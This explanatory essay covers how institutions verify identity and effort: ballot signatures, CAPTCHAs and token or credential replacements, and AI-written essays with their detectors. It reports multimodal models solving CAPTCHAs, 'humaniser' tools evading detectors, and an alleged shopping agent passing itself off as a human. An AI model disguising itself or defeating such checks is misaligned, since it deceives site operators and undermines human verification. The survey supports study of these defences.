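Critics of signature matching would stop comparing signatures but still ask people to sign. Japan did nearly the reverse with seals, mostly removing the stamp where nobody compared it and keeping it where an official did. The choice depends on whether the institution has another way to prove who signed. A registered seal protects a house sale because the register is a separate record, although a forger who copies the imprint could still pass the comparison.

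The critics are largely right about contracts, and the law already works as they propose. Signing makes people think before they commit and establishes when they agreed, even if nobody examines the signature. Banks have mostly stopped comparing signatures on cheques, but the signature still matters as the customer's order to pay. A bank can also refund a mistaken payment later.

Once an election office has separated a ballot from its envelope, nobody can find and remove a forged vote, so the office has to check the envelope first. Dropping signature comparison without a replacement would leave some states with almost no check on who filled in the ballot. The signed declaration still has value because signing falsely is a crime, but it helps only if someone notices the false signature.

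Election offices could accept a ballot if either the signature or an identity number matches. Washington's signature checks rejected 0.72 per cent of ballots and Texas's number checks rejected 12.38 per cent. If the errors were independent, requiring both to match would reject about 13 per cent of ballots. Accepting either would reject about 0.09 per cent, even with a number check as badly run as Texas's. The real figure would be higher, because new voters and those unfamiliar with the process probably fail both checks more often. A forger would need to match only the signature or the number, but would still have to steal the envelope.

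Offices could also text voters when an envelope arrives in their name, before anyone opens it. Someone who had not voted could then object, however good the forged signature was. This works only for voters whose current phone number is on file. The others would need a letter, which takes longer and can go missing in the post, as the stolen ballot did.

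## CAPTCHAs and the proof that a visitor is human

Many websites need to know whether a person or a program is filling in a form, but not who the person is. A program can open thousands of email accounts, post spam or buy up concert tickets much faster than a person can. Since the early 2000s, websites have used CAPTCHAs to keep programs out. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" and refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers pass for a person's.

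A CAPTCHA gives each visitor a task, such as copying distorted letters or choosing every picture that contains a bus. A correct answer is evidence of a human visitor only while the task is hard for programs. Even then, it shows only that some person did the task, and that person may not be the visitor. CAPTCHA farms pay people to solve puzzles for bots (programs that use websites automatically), so bots can still post spam even though the test correctly classifies the workers as human.

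### Visible puzzles and invisible scores

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that found CAPTCHAs on 15.2 million websites, of which Google's reCAPTCHA accounted for 97.3 per cent.

In the second version of reCAPTCHA, the visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google's software checks evidence such as mouse movements and cookies. If these look ordinary, the visitor goes through; otherwise the software shows a grid of pictures. The third version sets no task. It calculates a risk score from the visitor's behaviour, and the website decides what to do with visitors who score badly.

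Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, found that the second version relies heavily on cookies and browsing history. In practice, it tests whether a browser's history looks ordinary, which puts people who delete their cookies at a disadvantage. Sites that use the invisible score often send low-scoring visitors to the picture puzzle, so the puzzle remains as a fallback even where most visitors never see it.

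### How software overtook people

By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with over 99 per cent accuracy. Searles and colleagues asked 1,400 people to solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites use, and compared the results with those of published attacks.

| Type | Time, people | Accuracy, people | Time, software | Accuracy, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
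| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The software figures come from separate papers, so people and software did not face identical puzzles. The human score for distorted text is also harsh, because it measures how often people shown the same image agreed, and ignoring capital letters raised the average agreement from 65 to 85 per cent. People did better in *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study in which students and staff setting up real university accounts got 93 per cent of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles right, compared with 85 per cent for the software in the table.

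Plesner and colleagues then solved 100 per cent of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, against 68 to 71 per cent in earlier work. To get through, their program needed about as many puzzles as a person did. Google's scoring system was a bigger obstacle than the pictures. In one experiment it began to serve far more puzzles after 20 successful runs, and the researchers stopped the test after about 200.

### Results for multimodal models

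These attacks used programs trained for the task. A general-purpose model that can see a screen and operate a mouse needs no such training, and these models have improved quickly. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3 per cent of a set of modern puzzles, and every AI agent tested scored far lower. The set excluded distorted text and simple picture sorting because basic programs could already solve them.

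A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0 per cent of the puzzles, and the other models solved between 9.4 and 73.8 per cent. Four models read every distorted text correctly, but the best score for clicking a series of icons in order was 55.5 per cent. Success rates fell when the researchers put the puzzle on a cluttered page, and fell again when the test also checked how the model had moved and clicked.

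One response to this progress is to invent harder puzzles. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved and offers 125 new tasks that depend on understanding three-dimensional space, such as steering a sofa round a corner. People solved 94.1 per cent, in 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1 per cent at its medium setting and, in a single run through the tasks, 83.2 per cent at its highest. The human players were three of the paper's co-authors, so the public would probably do worse, although none of the three had built the tasks.

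A 20-point gap is interesting as a benchmark but does little to keep programs out. A program that passes 74.1 per cent of the time needs about 1.35 attempts for each success, only about a third more than one that always passes. A site could serve only the types of puzzle that models fail most often, such as those that involve following a scene over time, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent. But a puzzle generator can also supply training data. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 worked examples from their own generator, its score rose from 1.6 to 33.1 per cent, and it also improved on older kinds of CAPTCHA.

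Some models still get stuck on CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which one of Anthropic's most capable Claude models, trying to pick the odd shape out, went over the same images until the puzzle expired. One episode cannot establish a failure rate, but it fits the uneven results in the benchmarks. A site that chooses puzzles at random cannot count on showing a model one it finds hard.

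### What a solvable puzzle is still worth

The best argument for keeping CAPTCHAs is that they never had to be unbreakable. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, which was to set a task that is easy for a person but expensive for software. Spam is scalable in Herley's sense, so adding a small cost to each comment can make a whole campaign unprofitable, even if the spammer can always get past the CAPTCHA.

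The argument is sound, but the cost per attempt is tiny. Services that use people to solve CAPTCHAs sold a thousand answers for about a dollar in 2010, according to a study by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, and freely available software can only have lowered the price since. At that price, a CAPTCHA deters only abuse worth less than a tenth of a cent per attempt. That includes much comment spam, but a CAPTCHA won't deter a tout who expects to make $50 on a concert ticket.

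*Dazed & Confused* measured an average of 3.53 seconds per reCAPTCHA session. At $7.50 an hour, the paper's figure for the US minimum wage, a thousand sessions take $7.35 worth of honest visitors' time, about seven times what the attacker pays. The paper informally estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, mostly on the first version, which ended in 2014. The estimate assumes 100 million sessions a day throughout, so it could be far off in either direction.

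Websites don't pay for the time people spend solving CAPTCHAs, but they lose money when a customer gives up. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants, or 30 per cent, dropped out before finishing ten puzzles in a row. A single puzzle would drive away a smaller share of shoppers. If it drove away 1 per cent, and each lost customer was worth $5, the site would lose $50 for every 1,000 customers. If each fake account costs the site 10 cents, the puzzle would have to stop 500 of them per 1,000 customers to break even. A free email service may well see that many, but a small shop probably doesn't.

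Some visitors can't solve the puzzle at all. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, explains why in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021). Blind people cannot see a picture grid, and the usual alternative, a recording of distorted speech, shuts out people who are both deaf and blind. Puzzles are also hard for people with dyslexia or a learning disability. Audio puzzles are open to attack too. Plesner and colleagues cite a program that solved up to 71 per cent of them, and say that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many a visitor may solve. That limit also restricts the blind users who need the audio version.

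Google's latest experiment has the same weakness. McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, reports that the company is testing a check in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. People who can't do so get a visual or audio puzzle instead. This alternative is necessary, but a program can presumably request it too, in which case the gesture check adds no protection and only collects video of honest visitors' hands.

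### Tokens from a trusted device

The replacements mostly give up on testing the visitor's abilities. One approach relies on the device. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the general scheme behind them, Privacy Pass, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The website asks the browser for a token from an issuer that the site trusts.
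2. The device proves to an "attester" that it meets certain conditions. For an iPhone the attester is Apple, which checks that the device is genuine and the account in good standing.
3. The issuer signs a token without seeing its contents.
4. The browser hands over the signed token, and the website checks it against the issuer's public key and accepts it once.

The third step uses a blind signature. In simplified form, the issuer has a public key (n, e) and a private number d. The device picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m·rᵉ mod n, in which r hides m. The issuer raises this to the power d:

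(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r (mod n)

The device divides by r and gets mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The website can check it, since (mᵈ)ᵉ = m (mod n), but the issuer has never seen m and cannot link the token to the device that requested it. Apple knows which device requests a token but not which site it is for.

Device attestation is far better for privacy than reading someone's browsing history, but it is weak evidence of a human, because a genuine phone can sit in a rack with a hundred others and run a script. Most of the protection comes from the attester's limits on how many tokens each device can have, which force an attacker to buy more phones.

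The scheme also gives device makers a say in who may use the web. In May 2026, Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, cited a Google support page stating that Android phones need a recent version of Google's background software to complete reCAPTCHA's mobile verification. Some people remove that software to escape tracking. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that companies will be able to block them. People with old phones that no longer get updates may be shut out as well. A site that uses device tokens therefore needs another way to verify visitors, and attackers will target it.

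In June 2026, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, announced a plan for Private Access Control Tokens (PACTs) with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. A website that already has good reason to trust a visitor would issue an anonymous token, which the visitor could show to other sites. The fullest account, CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), compares the token to a CAPTCHA result that people can carry from site to site. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) adds that the online shopping company Shopify is involved and that the group intends to submit the protocol for standardisation.

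As of June, the partners had not settled what counts as good reason to trust a visitor. Earlier technical discussions suggest that they do not intend to exclude particular devices or browsers, but CBINEWS warns that the criteria may still make tokens harder for some people to get. The tokens carry no personal details, but they do not stop sites from tracking browsers in other ways. Control over who is admitted would pass from device makers to the websites that issue tokens, presumably above all those with the most logged-in users.

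### One credential per person

Neither kind of token stops one person from opening fifty accounts on fifty devices. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed "personhood credentials" in a paper of that name. By definition, an issuer gives each person only one such credential, and nobody can link its use on one site with its use on another, even if the issuer and the sites compare records.

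To get a credential, a person shows the issuer that they are a real person who does not already have one, for example by presenting a passport or turning up in person. The issuer certifies a secret number k on the person's phone. When the person visits a website, the phone can calculate a pseudonym for that site:

P = H(k, site name)

H is a hash function, like the one that digital signatures apply to a document, and nobody can practically reverse it. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the site that P comes from a properly issued credential without revealing k. A person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can limit them to one account or ban them permanently. Their pseudonyms on different sites look unrelated.

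A credential proves that an account is tied to one eligible person, though that person may have lent or sold the credential. Requiring credentials makes abuse at scale more expensive. A spammer who wants 1,000 accounts has to obtain credentials from 1,000 people, which would cost $20,000 if each charged $20, compared with about a dollar for 1,000 CAPTCHA answers.

The issuer alone decides who gets a credential, so a single government issuer could cut a citizen off from much of the internet. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, but that weakens the limit of one credential per person, because someone who qualifies with five issuers can hold five credentials. People without identity papers or a suitable phone would need another way to get a credential, and the issuer would have to replace credentials on lost phones without letting anyone collect a second.

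The best-known scheme of this kind, World, scans irises to avoid depending on governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it, so he has an interest in both the problem and the remedy. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs the person's eyes, and the system checks the resulting code against everyone already enrolled. This is a much harder comparison than matching a caller with one stored voiceprint. If two different people match by accident with probability f, the chance that the system wrongly refuses a newcomer after N people have enrolled is

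1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false match rate of one in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for logins, the system would wrongly refuse about 63 per cent of newcomers once 10,000 people had joined. Keeping wrongful refusals to 1 per cent with 10 million people enrolled would require a false match rate of about one in a billion. Irises have enough fine detail to make such rates plausible, but faces and voices do not.

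An iris, like a voice, cannot be replaced after a leak. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May. World also paid people in cryptocurrency to enrol, which is a questionable way to obtain consent and attracts the people most likely to sell their credentials.

### Limits, work and payment

A website can also restrict what any visitor can do, instead of checking whether each one is human. The simplest rule caps the number of requests from one internet address. The site keeps full control of the rule, and visitors need no new device. But thousands of people on a mobile network may share an address and use up its limit, while an attacker can spread requests over many addresses.

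Another method makes the visitor's computer do a computation. The site sends a random string c, and the browser has to find a number x such that the hash of c and x begins with, say, 20 zeros in binary. This takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average, while the site needs only one hash to check the answer. The method requires no personal information, but it makes people with old devices wait longer. A laptop that makes a million attempts a second finishes in about a second, while a phone a tenth as fast takes about ten, and attackers can buy faster machines than either.

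Websites can also charge directly for access. In 2025, Cloudflare began letting websites charge AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) for each request. Charging human visitors shuts out people who can't pay online, and card payments reveal much more about them than a puzzle does. A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest users, but they would still need the money.

### Bots that identify themselves

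Bots run by search engines and archives have long identified themselves by name, but anyone can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, a newer method that Cloudflare and others have been developing, uses signatures. The operator publishes a public key at a known web address, and its bot signs each request. The signature covers the site's name and the time, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere or later. The website fetches the key and uses it to check the signature. OpenAI's browsing agent has signed its requests since 2025.

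The signature identifies the operator that sent the bot, but doesn't show whether the bot will behave. Anyone can publish a key, so the site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, still has to decide which operators to admit. Small developers may find it hard to get admitted. Ordinary visitors need no new device and reveal nothing extra. But signatures only help with bots whose operators want to be recognised. Spammers will leave their bots' requests unsigned and have the bots pose as people, so the site still needs a way to handle unsigned traffic.

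### When a person sends an agent

All these checks were designed on the assumption that a bot is a bad sign, which was reasonable when few people had a program that could use a website for them. Now a customer may ask an AI agent to book a table or renew a prescription. The website then turns away a real customer if a CAPTCHA stops the agent, or mistakes the agent for a human if it solves the CAPTCHA. Song and colleagues treat passing such checks as a test of whether an agent can stand in for its user, while website operators regard the same ability as a breach.

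In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, alleging that the company passed its agent off as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. Both positions have some merit. Customers are entitled to help, and a blind customer may depend on it. An agent that reads a page and fills in a form is doing what assistive software already does. But the shop has to know that the order is real, and whom to bill or ban when something goes wrong.

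A shop could get all of that without knowing whether a human clicked. The customer could sign in once, with a passkey for instance, and give the agent a limited permission, such as one order of up to $100 before Friday. The agent would present the permission with a signed request, so the shop could see who had authorised the purchase and which company ran the agent. The customer could cancel the permission. Contract law already works roughly this way. The E-SIGN Act protects contracts that an electronic agent helped to form, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

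PACTs move in this direction, because authorised bots could hold tokens too. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) describes the protocol as a way to verify legitimate access by both people and AI agents. Adler and colleagues also suggest that someone could use a personhood credential to vouch for an agent. The owner would then be answerable for what the agent does, and a site that sells four tickets per person could apply that limit to the owner and all of their agents combined.

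It is not always enough that a person is responsible for what a visitor does. A dating site's members want to talk to a person, and an online consultation is supposed to collect what people think. Limiting each person to one credential would stop a lobbyist from submitting a thousand responses, but it would not stop people from submitting responses that a model wrote.

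## Writing samples as proof of ability and effort

Universities usually know who submitted an admissions essay, and they read it to judge whether that person can write and reason, and whether they made an effort. Employers use cover letters in a similar way, and scientific conferences use papers. A model can now write all three, so an applicant can be who they claim to be and still send a text that reveals nothing about their ability.

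### Why good writing used to reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. The act has to cost able people less than it costs others. Spence's main example was education, but the argument also fits a cover letter. Let G be the amount by which a good letter raises an applicant's expected earnings, a the cost of writing one for an able applicant, and b the cost for a less able one. Only the able applicant finds the letter worth writing when

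a < G < b

Suppose a good letter is worth $30 to whoever sends it. An able applicant can write one in 20 minutes, which costs $10 of their time, while a less able one would need two hours, which costs $60. Only the able applicant sends a good letter, so the employer can use it to decide whom to hire, even if the job involves no writing. If software cuts both costs to $1, everyone sends a good letter and the employer can't tell the applicants apart. An able applicant who still writes unaided spends $10 on a letter that looks no better than the others.

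A letter also shows interest. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that an employer may have 250 or more candidates and wants to know how much each of them wants the job. Someone who spends an evening on one application probably wants that job, but someone who uses software to write a hundred tailored letters in the same time has not shown a preference for any of the jobs.

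### Cover letters on a freelance marketplace

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 posts for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications to them, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released near the middle of this period, in November 2022.

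They had a language model score the proposals against nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had understood the task. Tailoring to the job counted double, but scored zero if the proposal was almost identical to another from the same freelancer. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release.

In that earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they would pay more for good English or a professional tone. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even among applications from the same freelancer. Freelancers who spent longer were also more likely to complete the job successfully once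 hired.

Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, those that took less time scored higher. By the spring of 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen from $26 to about $15, and the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29. Better proposals no longer predicted successful work.

Because the website does not record ability, Galdin and Silbert used a model to estimate whether employers began to hire less able people. They inferred each freelancer's ability from the price and the effort, using only data from before ChatGPT, and then simulated the same market without proposals. Employers in the simulation hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. A freelancer's reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the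 variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge it by. They gave more weight to price, which hurt the more able freelancers because they tended to charge more.

These percentages describe a market in which proposals are worthless. The remaining $15 premium suggests that proposals in the real market still had some value. The simulation also does not let employers adopt another test, such as a small paid trial, so it probably overstates the long-run damage.

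The simulated employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. In the inequality for keeping or retiring a practice, their L is close to zero, so they have little reason to pay for a better check. The more able freelancers bear most of the loss, but they don't choose how employers screen applicants.

Other research on cover letters is more mixed. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that access to the AI tool on the same website brought freelancers more replies from employers and improved weaker writers' letters most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI also improved weaker applicants' letters, but they got no more interviews, because the improvement was mainly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Interviewed in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur or sharpen differences in skill,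 depending on the conditions. For example, the gap between good and bad letters could widen if able people also get more out of the tools.

### Markers and early detectors

An institution that wants to keep the essay can forbid AI and try to catch those who use it. Two early studies suggested that neither people nor software could reliably detect AI use.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Reading in England in summer 2023. The researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts, written entirely by GPT-4, in take-home exams for five psychology modules. The markers, who did not know about the test, flagged four scripts for any kind of concern, so 94 per cent went unflagged. The AI scripts also scored about half a grade boundary higher than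 those of real students, although they did worse in the one final-year module, which had only three AI scripts.

Reading's markers had guidance on spotting misconduct but no detection software. The researchers made detection as easy as they could by submitting the model's answers unedited. Students who wanted to cheat would presumably take more care.

Software could not reliably detect AI-written text at the time. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which caught only 26 per cent of such text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the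 average fell to 11.6 per cent. Many detectors then treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns that these figures may not apply to current systems. The evidence since then conflicts. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research relevant to medical students, gives a median false-flag rate of 55.7 per cent for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2 per cent for native speakers. A much larger set of real applications to a US master's programme points the other way.

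### An admissions ban that most applicants broke

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and signed a statement that they had not received prohibited help. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labelled AI-written with high confidence. It flagged almost nothing from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants (69.3 per cent of international applicants and 38.6 per cent of domestic ones). These figures are probably too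 low, because a detector set to avoid wrongly flagging human writing misses some AI text.

The prohibition therefore failed to stop most applicants from using AI, and a signed promise did not help much. The programme did not screen essays for AI, but Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay still reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the typical AI user, who submitted more than one. This estimate compares applicants who were similar in about 400 other respects. When they also compared essays of similar quality, the penalty rose to about 6 points. Unmeasured differences between AI users and other applicants could explain part of this.

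In an experiment, five admissions officers gave lower scores to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality, so they seem to have marked essays down on suspicion. Their suspicions were better than chance but unreliable. Given one human and one AI essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero classed almost a third as human. An unenforced ban can thus penalise some honest applicants because of a reader's hunch, which they have no way to contest. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

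### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations if few people cheat. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. If 24 or fewer of the essays are AI-written, the detector will, on average, flag more human essays than AI-written ones.

| AI-written essays among 1,000 | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are correct |
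|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | about 45% |

The detector is the same in both rows. If p is the share of essays written by AI, c the share of those that the detector catches, and w the share of human essays it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·w)

A teacher needs a rough idea of how many students cheat to interpret a flag from an AI detector. If almost nobody in the class cheats, a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

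Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of essays written without help and its errors are independent, a student who writes 30 such essays has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same student's style may trigger the detector repeatedly. In that case fewer students are falsely accused, but those students are accused several times, and a disciplinary panel may mistake the repetition for proof.

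A detector with a much lower false-flag rate largely solves this problem. At 0.1 per cent, the second row would contain about one false accusation instead of 20. GPTZero's record on the older admissions essays suggests such rates are possible on some kinds of writing. But even a correct flag shows only that software produced the wording.

### Edited text and disguised text

Many institutions allow students to use AI to correct their grammar or improve their style, but detectors cannot reliably distinguish this from having a model write the whole text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran 642 research paper abstracts, along with versions that a language model had rewritten, through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram.

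| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after an AI rewrite | 64% | 38% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The same abstracts after an AI rewrite | 80% | 49% |

They then passed the AI texts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and the detectors flagged about 4 per cent or fewer. If the 300 cheats in the earlier example all used such a program, a detector that caught 4 per cent of them would find 12 and wrongly flag 14 honest students. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly uses AI for polishing is more likely to be punished than one who disguises a generated essay.

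The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors. The researchers' prompt asked for a rewrite, not just grammar corrections, so some universities would object to the result. The researchers also did not check whether the disguised text still made sense. Still, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports a similar problem with reviews that people wrote and AI polished. Pangram classed 74.7 per cent of them as human and GPTZero only 10.5 per cent, so whether a reviewer was penalised would depend on which detector the conference used.

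Enforcement would also be uneven across subjects. Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of recent original abstracts in chemistry and 26.6 per cent in theology. Theologians may use AI more, but both detectors also gave higher scores to text with many long and academic words.

Like voice detectors, text detectors perform worse on unfamiliar generators, although commercial products cope better than free ones. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for teachers, describes detection tools as quite effective on the raw output of chatbots. They can therefore help catch people who submit that output unedited, but a score alone does not justify punishment. GPTZero itself advised in its early years that its results "should not be used to punish students".

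Universities differ widely in how much they rely on AI detectors. Curtin University in Australia switched off the detector in its essay-checking software from January 2026. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) describes much stricter rules, under which students may lose their degrees and their supervisors may be suspended if a detector scores a thesis above 20 per cent. Commercial detectors have scored a Chinese text from the year 675 above 50 per cent. A university that imposes such penalties should at least know how often its detector is wrong, and the paper recommends making vendors publish independently audited error rates.

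### Supervised exams and oral defences

Watching students do the work is more reliable. In a supervised exam, they have to write without a model, so the text is again evidence of their own ability. Scarfe and colleagues call this a simple remedy, though it does not help with coursework. They explain that universities had moved away from supervised exams because home exams save money and space, suit students with mental health conditions or outside responsibilities, and are popular with students, which matters to universities that compete for fees. Supervised exams also favour people who write quickly and remember well, and cannot easily test a month of research.

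Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. Drafts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can write an early draft as easily as a final one. An in-person oral defence is harder to fake, because the student has to answer an examiner's unseen questions about the essay.

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. For 1,000 students, a 15-minute conversation with two examiners takes 500 staff hours, on top of marking the essays. Supervising the same students in a two-and-a-half-hour written exam, with one invigilator for every 40 students, takes about 63. These figures are illustrative, but the gap is large enough to explain why universities rarely give every student an oral.

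Choosing students at random would take less time. If a university examined one essay in five, it would spend 100 hours, and a student who cheated on ten essays would have an 89 per cent chance of having to defend at least one. Random choice also avoids the bias of a detector, and being called in would not imply suspicion, as it would if the university questioned only flagged students.

Oral defences also raise a fairness problem. An oral examiner hears the student's accent and sees their face, whereas Reading's markers did not know whose scripts they were marking. Students who stammer, are deaf or have severe anxiety may do badly for reasons unrelated to the subject. They need an alternative, such as typing answers to the same questions in a supervised room.

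### Secured and open work

Since 2025 the University of Sydney has divided its assessments into two kinds. In secured assessments, which are meant to establish that students have learned, staff supervise students in person and decide whether to allow AI. In open assessments, which are meant to help students learn, students may use AI and the university does not try to police how.

This removes the rule that detectors cannot enforce. Teachers can still assign unsupervised essays, but these no longer count as proof of unaided ability, and teachers don't have to guess who wrote what. The university doesn't have to secure every task, as long as each student passes enough secured ones over the degree to cover what a graduate should know.

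Sydney's split gives supervised assessments more weight, so illness or a bad day does more damage to a student's marks. Marks for open work also become harder to interpret, because a high one may reflect a good student, a good model or a paid subscription. An employer who reads only the average on a transcript cannot tell how much of it came from each kind of assessment.

### Work trials

Employers can ask candidates to do a sample of the job instead of writing a letter about it. A programmer could fix a real fault, or a translator could work on a page under supervision. If the job allows AI, the trial can too, and the employer learns how well the candidate works with it. Freelancer.com already lets employers split a job into parts and pay for each separately, so an employer can start with a small part.

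Paying 250 applicants $40 an hour for a two-hour trial would cost $20,000. Paying five would cost $400, but the employer would still have to choose the five, which the letter used to help with. If trials are unpaid, applicants give up their time for nothing, and people with full-time jobs or children to look after are least able to do so. A short supervised test for everyone, followed by a paid trial for a few, spreads the burden better, though it takes longer than reading a letter.

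### Limits on submissions

When writing takes less effort, people also have more texts to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and it adopted experimental rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the rules to AI, which has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore feared a flood of submissions, lower quality, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

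STOC's call for papers allows each person to be an author on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose substantive use. Anyone who needs an exception can ask the committee chair.

The video works like a short oral defence without the questions. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on screen and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all the videos would take the committee's 99 members about seven hours each, which is manageable. The author could still read out a script that a model wrote, which a live question would expose much faster than the video would.

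STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, even with a limit on how many each author could send. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. A per-person limit stops one author from sending 40 papers, but it does not stop a thousand new authors from sending one each. No one can know how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

ICLR, a large AI conference, went further for 2027. According to ICLR, it allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This limits submissions from newcomers, but it treats them worse than established researchers even when their work is good. According to STOC's committee, ICLR nevertheless received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before.

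The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reported that AI tools had enabled lead scientists to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Since September 2025 it has accepted only six applications a year from each lead scientist. It also refuses to treat applications that AI has "substantially developed" as the applicant's original ideas, and can refer cases to misconduct investigators or end a grant. Its 2025 notice sets no threshold for "substantially".

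The limit is much easier to enforce than the ban because the agency only has to count applications. To enforce the ban, it relies on applicants' honesty and on detection software, which has the problems described above. According to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the University of California, San Francisco requires its lead scientists to certify that AI did not substantially develop their applications. The experience of the master's programme suggests that many people will sign such a statement whether or not it is true, although a scientist who could lose a grant has more reason to be careful.

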